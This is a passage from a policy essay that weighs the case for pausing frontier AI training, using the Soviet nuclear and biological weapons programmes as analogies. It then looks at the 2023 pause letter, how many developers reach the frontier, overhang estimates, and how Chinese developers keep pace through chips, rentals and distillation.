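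The Soviets had prepared to resume testing while the moratorium was still in force. According to minutes printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA told American officials afterwards that the logistics had probably been under way since the spring of 1961 and the heavy build-up in the north since July. Design work, he said, had obviously gone on vigorously ever since 1958. The moratorium had stopped the explosions but not the work leading up to them, so when it ended, the Soviets had nearly three years of untested designs to try. This is a good historical example of the rebound that people fear after a long pause in AI training.

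American preparations were patchier. In April 1961 one of the two main weapons laboratories asked to start laying cables and building at the Nevada test site so that it would really be ready, but was told in May that the matter was too sensitive. That summer Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended preparing to resume testing, in his *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*. A Gallup poll in July found the public two to one in favour of testing. *August 1961*, a State Department list of documents, shows that officials were exchanging memos about a possible announcement by late August. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of the records for the National Security Archive, say that pressure to test on both sides ended the moratorium. The Soviets moved first, but the Americans might well have done the same within a year.

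The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but it didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets had. Kennedy spent part of that time on diplomacy, so the United States was less than eight months behind in readiness, but the side that had respected the spirit of the halt did lose time by doing so.

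The Soviets gained the biggest bomb, as Japan had gained the biggest battleship, but in 1963 American officials were still promising the Senate that they would "maintain our superiority", which suggests that they didn't think the country had lost its lead. The damage to trust was clearer. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another moratorium without controls, according to the State Department's *October 1961*. In November the American negotiator told the Geneva conference that there was "no chance whatsoever" of a promise not to test before a treaty was in place, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

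Yet the broken moratorium led to a more durable agreement, the treaty of 1963. Fallout from the new tests alarmed the public and helped push governments to sign it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. To win over the Senate, the administration promised to keep the laboratories strong and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing if another country broke the treaty. France and China didn't sign, and China, which had started its programme in the 1950s, tested its first bomb in 1964.

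### Biological weapons after 1969

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. Its programme had just reached fruition after 25 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The country destroyed its stocks within about three years and kept only defensive research. Britain had already given up its own programme. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, but the work was stagnating by the end of the 1960s. Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept genuine genetics out of Soviet biology until 1964.

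A ban on developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet leadership had already approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971.

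The new programme used 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. Seven or eight of the plants together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents with delivery systems. But Leitenberg also reports that the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains, without the genetic changes that had been the point of the expansion, and that the delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States, which had ended its own programme, but it gained less than the size of the effort suggests.

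Soviet researchers also kept learning from the American programme after it ended. Almost every line of their later research followed something already visible in that programme, and the US Defense Department had carelessly published details of its germ bomblets, some as late as 1972. The most valuable help came from ordinary science. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a leading Soviet biologist, Aleksandr Baev, who said that a 1969 American paper in *Nature* and news of new funding from Congress alerted him to what was coming. Genetic engineering then developed in open Western laboratories, which Nixon's decision didn't affect.

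### Did Soviet planners believe the Americans had stopped?

Nixon's halt to the American biological weapons program was public, and foreign reporters watched the destruction of the stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and afterwards complained that the visit had been superficial. All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB told them that American work was continuing and that they had to match it. Some of them found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

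The top leaders' beliefs are much harder to establish because the records of the decision are still secret. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known the truth, since they saw the raw reports, but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the germ programme, would have had good reason to claim that Nixon had merely moved the work into universities and private companies, and nobody in Moscow could easily have proved him wrong.

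American officials made this worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research, and after November 1969 they had a double agent claim that a secret offensive programme had survived. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception had stopped by the middle of the year.

It's unclear how much harm the deception did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, think the Soviets increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He added that later Central Committee papers never mention it and that Soviet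 intelligence never found a site where the Americans could have been doing the work. Both statements can be true if the deception affected how much of the weapon the Soviets made but not whether they made it.

The halt probably wasn't the main cause of the expansion. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including an existing programme that needed a new purpose, scientists who wanted money for genetics, and a military that copied almost any new American technology. The scientists' chief spokesman, Yuri Ovchinnikov, supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but everything for one weapon. The list doesn't include an opportunity created by Nixon's withdrawal. That explanation also fits poorly with Ovchinnikov and Smirnov's argument that the Americans were still ahead and still working. Their argument would have been at least as strong if the American programme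 really had continued.

Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have helped the opponents of germ weapons in the debate in Moscow. Some Soviet officers thought these weapons were useless in the nuclear age, and now the Americans seemed to agree. Those officers would have had a better case if the United States had been able to prove that it had stopped. But secrecy made the Soviet expansion more attractive in one respect, because an enemy that didn't know about the new weapons couldn't prepare defences against them.

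The American halt doesn't appear to have led new countries to start biological weapons programmes. Iraq and South Africa started theirs in the following decades, but both were preoccupied with enemies in their own regions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Battleships took years to build, in yards that foreign naval attachés knew about, so the naval powers managed without inspectors, although some navies quietly exceeded the limits on individual ships. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere were also hard to hide, but the preparations for them were much easier to hide. The 1963 test ban treaty held partly because it banned only what other countries could detect. Biological weapons production is hard to detect because a weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. The outside world got firm evidence of the Soviet programme from a defector in 1989, 17 years after the Biological Weapons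 Convention was signed.

AI development shares features with all three. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a shipyard, but an outsider can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, much as a visitor couldn't tell what Biopreparat's buildings were for. Developers could also prepare for a large training run unseen during a pause, as governments could for a nuclear test. Current proposals for joint pauses therefore depend heavily on inspection. The cruiser example also shows the risk of narrow limits, since a cap on training runs above a certain size would encourage developers to improve models in other ways.

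Soviet biologists learned from American work much as followers in AI learn from the leaders, though they had no American product that they could use every day. In the terms of the L − kP rule, the Soviet k rose above 1 after 1969, mostly because of new money and a new science that would have arrived anyway. The naval halt looks very different, because ships take steel, money and time, and Japan couldn't add a shipyard by reading about a better design. In AI, chip factories have similar physical limits, while training methods are closer to the biology.

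Stopping also saved these governments money. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes the Japanese delegates on escaping "the burden of defense that stifles our industry". An AI company that stops loses customers and investors, so it has a stronger reason to resume than a navy did. Unlike a battleship, though, an AI model might endanger the country that builds it. The biological programmes are a closer comparison in this respect. In 1937 a Soviet researcher who had infected himself with plague travelled to Moscow, and he and two people he infected died. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A country that stops this kind of work is safer from its own accidents whatever its rivals do, though the world may not be safer if a careless rival expands its work.

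The biggest difference between these halts and an AI pause is how much a country stood to lose by coming second. With 60% of the American tonnage, Japan could still expect to defend its own waters. A country with a slightly worse nuclear arsenal could still deter an attack, and Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had thousands of nuclear ones. Many people who oppose an AI pause think second place could be permanent. None of these governments believed that about the weapons it gave up, and they might not have stopped if they had.

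## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the developers that followed

The best-known proposal for an AI pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, and the letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly.

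Under the letter's proposal, the laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The laboratories could keep refining their existing models. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause.

Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and the total later passed 31,000. Elon Musk signed, and The Decoder also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and three researchers from Google's DeepMind.

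No leading developer announced a pause. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, said he wouldn't comply and preferred regulation. It isn't clear that complying would have slowed a developer much. Later that year, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, summarised a debate on pausing. He says most people thought the companies needed more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway, so a developer could have agreed to the pause and changed nothing. The debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter proposing it.

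The letter therefore can't show what a pause does. But the two years after it show how many developers arrive when nobody pauses.

### Twelve developers in just over two years

Musk seems to have been planning to compete when he signed, since Gizmodo's report on the letter already called him a "based AI" developer. He launched xAI in July 2023. Its Grok-3 model, released in February 2025, was the first known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Epoch's estimates imply that training Grok-3 took about 22 times as much computing power as training GPT-4. If OpenAI had paused in 2023, people would probably have said that the pause let xAI into the race.

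By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4. Another 22 might have used that much. Many of these figures are rough, because companies often keep their training compute secret and Epoch has to infer it from test scores, which gives estimates that are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Twelve developers made the 33 models, including eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. Of the 33, only GPT-4 existed when the letter came out, so the number of developers at this scale rose from one to twelve in 27 months. Most of the newcomers, such as Google, Meta and Huawei, were established companies that scaled up, but xAI and the French company Mistral were both founded in 2023.

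Fewer developers are near the frontier, because the largest training runs grew too. Epoch counts a model as near the largest training run if it used more than a tenth as much compute. Five developers on its list meet that threshold.

| Who counts as a player | Number | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations by June 2025 | 12 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco |
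| Trained a model with more compute than GPT-4 by June 2025 | 7 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Zhipu, ByteDance |
| Trained a model with over a tenth of Grok-3's compute by June 2025 | 5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta |
| Within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026 | 6 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek |

Meta is in the third row only because of a model it was still training. The last row, from the United Nations University, uses a different measure, the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of the time. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in this group but have no models among Epoch's 33, so a count based on compute can miss important competitors. Arena votes can also make models look closer than they are. On the Artificial Analysis index in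 late 2026, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader.

The number of developers at the frontier may not be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a few organisations increasingly dominate the frontier. Epoch's central estimate projects about 235 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, but only 11 near the size of the largest training run that year. The number of models above any fixed level rises quickly, partly because training at that level keeps getting cheaper.

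If the leaders stop, however, the frontier stops moving. A developer that reached GPT-4's scale in 2025 was well behind the leaders, but it would have been roughly level with them if they had stopped in March 2023. On these figures, a halt lasting until June 2025 could have left about twelve developers at the frontier instead of five, even if it prompted no one to found a new company. The estimate of twelve is probably too high, because it assumes the followers would have moved just as fast with no newer models to learn from and no leader pulling away.

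The six-month pause the letter called for would have made far less difference. It would have ended in September 2023, and the first model on Epoch's list from a developer other than OpenAI, Inflection-2, came out that November. Judging by releases, no other developer would have caught up with GPT-4 before the pause ended.

### Would a pause have helped China?

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", Prakash reports. He still thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he feared a race to the bottom in which companies released models they didn't understand. But he wanted the industry to agree on its own safeguards, because he thought few people in government knew enough to set them well.

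Schmidt's objection applies to a pause that leaves China out. The letter called for a pause that included all the key developers, but it offered no way to get Chinese companies to join. People debating a pause still have different proposals in mind. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue that Alexander published in 2026, one speaker keeps proposing a joint pause with China while the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the campaign group PauseAI as saying that its proposed treaty would need China's signature.

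Chinese developers were not close behind the leaders in 2023. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, that March, and investors were so disappointed that the company lost $3 billion in market value. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the product wasn't perfect and said he was launching it "because the market demands it". Baidu was well behind and was already hurrying, although there had been no pause to encourage it.

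Later events support Schmidt's view that Chinese developers could make good use of extra time, but they also show that continuing at full speed didn't preserve the American lead. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025, and the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The report calls the gap "effectively closed", which is too strong. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and the best open-weight model came from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese developers also owed some of their progress to following closely behind the American leaders, so we can't tell from their speed since 2023 how fast they would have gone if those leaders had stopped.

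The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a more general version of Schmidt's point in a series of posts called "Slowing AI". He thought that slowing all dangerous AI development equally would have almost no downside. But a cap on capability or compute slows only the developers that have reached it, which shrinks their lead over everyone else. He thought such a cap could be worse than doing nothing, since the leading developers in 2023 seemed relatively careful.

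The March 2023 letter proposed a cap at the level of GPT-4. It would have stopped OpenAI from going further while allowing everyone else to train models as powerful as GPT-4. If every developer had complied, the followers could have caught up but not overtaken OpenAI, whereas if only the careful ones had complied, a less careful developer could have passed them.

### Nora Belrose's predictions

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made ten predictions about a pause that only some countries joined. Astral Codex Ten quotes them all. Among other things, she expected the least careful researchers to work, possibly remotely, for laboratories in countries that hadn't paused, and governments there to invest heavily while they had a chance to get ahead. She expected illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to rent computers abroad. She also expected the pause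 to slow safety research, because researchers would need official approval for work that might make models more capable.

No country has paused, so there is still no direct evidence for most of this. The prediction that has gained the most support since then is Belrose's, that developers would get round a limit on model size by building smaller models that used their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more efficiently. DeepSeek did something close to this without any pause. According to Stanford HAI, its R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, although none of DeepSeek's models is among Epoch's 33. A cap on training compute at GPT-4's level would probably have allowed R1.

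The political predictions are harder to judge. Belrose expected hostility, perhaps even war, between countries that paused and countries that didn't. *We're Not Ready*, also from 2023, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues, with "very low confidence", that an American ban on large training runs would probably do good even if enforcement was weak and nothing slowed chip production, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. The low confidence seems fair, since nobody had tried such a ban.

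Finally, Belrose predicted that as rivals caught up, pressure would grow to end the pause quickly, so governments couldn't lift it in stages. This matters if developers have stored up a lot of unused computing power by then.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

Chips that pile up during a pause could make progress jump when the pause ends. People call this stored-up potential an overhang, and it includes ideas as well as chips. Alexander thinks a pause might slow research only a little, by leaving fewer big models to test ideas on, so developers would also have better methods ready. The world would then get one much more powerful model instead of a series of slightly better ones, each of which people could study and correct.

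Matthew Barnett adds in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments could foresee the jump and might be afraid to end the pause. They might keep extending it, which would let the overhang grow, or lift it very slowly.

Epoch's projections give a rough idea of the size of the overhang. In its central case, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If available compute kept growing at that rate during a pause, developers could train with about 2.1 times as much compute after six months and 4.6 times as much after a year. Both increases are much smaller than the 22-fold increase from GPT-4 to Grok-3, so the overhang from the letter's pause would have been modest compared with the growth that happened anyway.

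The overhang could also have been smaller. About three quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, comes from companies tripling their spending on their largest computing cluster each year. If they had held spending steady during the pause, better chips and longer training runs would have raised the available compute by only about 1.5 times in a year. So the size of an overhang depends on whether companies keep buying chips they can't use for training. In 2023 they would have had some reason to keep buying, because under the letter's terms they could still run their existing models for customers. A long pause with no end date would probably have deterred more investors.

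Adding compute has also proved a less reliable way to get a jump in capability than it seemed in 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people, although Epoch estimates that it used about three times as much compute as GPT-4. This weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which doubling the chips produces a sudden leap. But researchers could still develop new training methods on existing models during a pause and apply them to much larger ones afterwards, much as Soviet weapons designers kept working through the test moratorium.

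### How much of a one-year delay survives

Faster progress after a pause would cancel part of the delay. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. But he thought the effects of a pause in the West alone, with no limits on making chips, were ambiguous. He expected growth to be faster afterwards and some development to move to places with laxer rules.

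A reader asked which places would be laxer, since Silicon Valley was already close to the least regulated place on Earth for technology. Christiano replied that anywhere that didn't pause would be laxer than a West that did. He agreed that an American pause would slow AI down materially, because talent and chips don't move freely to other countries. In the long run he expected progress to return a good part of the way to its old path, but said it was an open question whether this rebound would be 10%, 50% or 90%.

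If the rebound cancels a share r of the delay, a pause of P months leaves a lasting delay of (1 − r)P. A rebound also changes the leader's position. Suppose that only the country that paused speeds up afterwards, while its rival keeps a constant share k of its normal speed throughout. The L − kP rule then becomes

L − (k − r)P

For a one-year pause by a leader that starts seven months ahead of a rival moving at full speed (k = 1), this gives:

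| Share of the delay lost | Lasting delay | Leader's speed in the year after the pause, if the whole rebound happens then | Leader's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 months | 1.1 times normal | −3.8 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 1.5 times normal | 1 month |
| 90% | 1.2 months | 1.9 times normal | 5.8 months |

A 90% rebound makes the pause almost useless as a delay and squeezes nearly two years of progress into one, but it also restores most of the leader's lead. Two common objections to a pause therefore conflict. If chips and ideas accumulate during the pause so that progress soon returns to its old path, the country that paused won't stay far behind.

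They can both be partly right. In this example, the rival is ahead for at least the last five months of the pause, whatever happens later, and if AI is already close to being dangerous, that might be long enough to cause harm. The rival could also buy the chips the leader isn't using, or learn from the leader's burst of progress after the pause. Either would make the figures in the last column worse for the leader.

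Nobody has measured r. The nearest thing to an estimate is Lifland's result that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. About 94% of the delay was lost, mostly because other research continued during it, not because progress sped up afterward. A halt that also covered research should lose less.

Christiano was ambivalent about an early pause partly because he thought a year of delay in 2023 was worth much less than a year of delay later. Several others in the debate wanted to wait mainly for the same reason.

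### Pausing late, for less than the lead

Alexander calls their alternative a "surgical pause". The leader would keep developing AI until just before it becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and then stop for slightly less time than its lead. If the West were two years ahead of China, he writes, the right length would be 1.9999 years. The leading company could pause alone, though it would gain more time if others joined.

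Nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how far ahead the leader is, so supporters of the idea suggest being very cautious about both. For example, if the leader thinks it is seven months ahead but is really only five, a six-month pause lets a rival working at full speed overtake it.

The case for waiting to pause looks better now than it did in 2023. Belrose argued that researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of the early theory had been right. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to be informative, six months of safety research on GPT-4 would have missed a lot.

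But the time available has shrunk. In Alexander's example, the United States led China by two years, and many estimates now put that lead at around seven months. A single company has even less time. In March 2023 OpenAI was the only developer with a model at GPT-4's scale, and the first rival on Epoch's list came eight months later. Three years later, three American competitors were close behind Anthropic on the Arena leaderboard. The leading company could now use the whole American lead over China for safety work only if those competitors stopped too.

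## How Chinese developers keep close to American ones

Whether the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how close Chinese developers are and how much their progress relies on American developers. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

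### Four months or ten

This is the backward-looking gap, and small differences in score can change it by months. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November. If Qwen3 counts as o3's equal, it was three months behind; otherwise, even Kimi K2 Thinking had not caught up with o3 after nearly seven months. Epoch's margins of error are two or three points either way, so these scores can't show whether Qwen3 matched o3. The average over several years is more reliable than any single measurement.

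The choice of tests affects the estimated gap even more. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. A US government study published in May 2026 found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers are tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to, so the lowest estimates probably understate how far behind their models are.

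The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened afterwards. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in the summer the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, though it compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that a gap of three to six months might grow to nine. Some of that change comes from how the gap is measured, because Artificial Analysis had just added some tests to its index, and Chinese models do slightly worse on them.

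Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often use their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. This adjustment, which is one writer's judgement, would raise Epoch's average for the American lead from seven months to nine. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts the lead at about eight months and expects Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

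### Their own researchers and chips

China has many good AI researchers. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. A growing number of those who studied in China stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Chinese developers have made real inventions. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined DeepSeek's methods after its success in early 2025. He concluded that some were "genuinely new" and that American developers had found others independently, as Fortune (2025) reported. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, says Chinese developers lead the world in research on making models more efficient. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee, says that distillation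 campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress, since copying can improve a model only so much.

Chinese developers' main shortage is chips. The American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

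Chinese developers can compete with so few chips because export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. A developer short of chips can still put most of them into one big model, but this leaves fewer for experiments and customers. *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, says that Moonshot reportedly had to stop taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have the computing power to serve them.

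### American chips, bought, smuggled and rented

Much of Chinese developers' computing power comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two thirds of it by the end of 2027.

Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in other chips. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. When Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

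Chinese developers get American chips mainly by renting them abroad. American rules long barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand.

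IFP adds that foreign factories may also be making chips for Chinese front companies, and that the United States doesn't enforce its limits on those factories. It estimates that these routes together shrink the American advantage from 50–100 times in making AI computing power to about 10 times in access to it.

The US government began to close the rental route in autumn 2026. After a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed releases because it lacked advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that the region now had unused computing capacity. If both are right, the rules had an effect within weeks. The rules could still change quickly. The House of Representatives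 voted 369 to 22 in January to give the department more authority over this kind of rental, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill when Banyan Hill wrote about it.

### Ideas, cheaper data and theft

Followers also learn from the leaders without using their models or chips. Researchers gossip, change jobs, and work out from public information how a rival did something. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Epoch also uses "four minute mile" for the boost followers get just from knowing something can be done, as with OpenAI's o1.

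The leaders also influence what followers work on. A source in China told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be building self-driving cars now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with a doubt raised in the moratorium debate about whether anyone else would have scaled up language models if OpenAI hadn't.

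Training data gets cheaper with time. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems, such as mathematical ones, and learns from the attempts that work. American companies devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. This training requires environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results. The leading developers pay a premium for the newest environments, and the sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical developers, one of which waits a few months, pays a tenth of the price for the same training and can spend the savings on something else. The figure of a tenth is illustrative, but developers can save money this way without cheating.

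Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be the fastest way to catch up, because whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. IFP says that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. A thief could take a model before its release, so American companies wouldn't be protected by keeping their best models to themselves for months. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and build on it. For now, theft is a danger to any lead, but it isn't needed to explain the lead that Epoch has measured.

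### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, and records its answers and any visible reasoning. The developer can discard bad answers, such as code that fails when run. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same text, much as it earlier trained the student to imitate text from the internet.

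Distillation takes little computing power because the student model learns from the teacher model's worked solutions. A model that learns mathematics by trial and error uses most of its computing power on attempts that fail. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can also target a particular skill by choosing what to ask the teacher. CNAS adds that distillation has many legitimate uses. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing it. American companies object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's outputs in violation of its terms of use, often through disguised accounts.

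DeepSeek used the method to train a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. Both models were DeepSeek's, so the experiment isn't evidence of copying from Americans. The small model also started out weak, and a developer a few months behind the frontier would presumably gain less.

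A student model's quality depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer can collect and partly on how much computing power the developer has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. IFP argues that a student gains less the smaller it is compared with its teacher. If so, limits on chips also make distillation less useful, and restrictions on chips and on distillation reinforce each other.

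### Is distillation worth half the lead?

The most widely quoted estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers also comes from IFP, and ChinaTalk summarises it. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. From limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch and others measure.

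Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so every doubling should be worth the same number of months. Sixteen times is four doublings, which makes each of them worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are then worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, and 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison. For a compute advantage of R times, the lead in months is

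3.25 × log₂R

Estimates of R differ a lot. IFP itself uses about 10 in its report on automated AI research. Epoch's count of where new AI chips have gone since 2022 gives a ratio of just over 7 between the United States and China, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, though this compares whole countries, not their leading developers. The choice makes a large difference to how much distillation has to explain:

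| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Months left to explain if the measured lead is 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 9.1 months | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 |

How much lead a doubling of compute gives is also uncertain. Suppose that American and Chinese developers use equally good methods, but the Americans have 16 times the compute. Their lead is then the time it takes for better methods and more compute to bring a combined 16-fold improvement. If that takes 13 months, the improvement is about 13-fold a year. Epoch's central projection has the compute for the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year, which leaves about 2.8-fold for better methods. But according to IFP's report, training may be getting more efficient by a factor of ten or more each year. A tenfold gain would make the combined improvement 46-fold a year, which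 would put a developer with a sixteenth of the compute less than nine months behind and leave only about two months to be explained by distillation.

The measured lead may also be too short, because American companies may hold models back. If the real lead is nine months and compute alone would produce a lead of thirteen, distillation shortens it by four months rather than six and a half.

The weakest assumption is that a leading Chinese developer's gains from Claude or ChatGPT can be estimated from what DeepSeek's small models gained from a teacher model they could use freely. Without that assumption, the 6.5 months are only what compute doesn't explain, and could equally come from cheap training data, published ideas or Chinese inventions. ChinaTalk thinks other ways of following American developers bring the total to somewhat more than 6.5 months. It doubts that Chinese inventions explain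 much, since American developers can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries soon spread to them.

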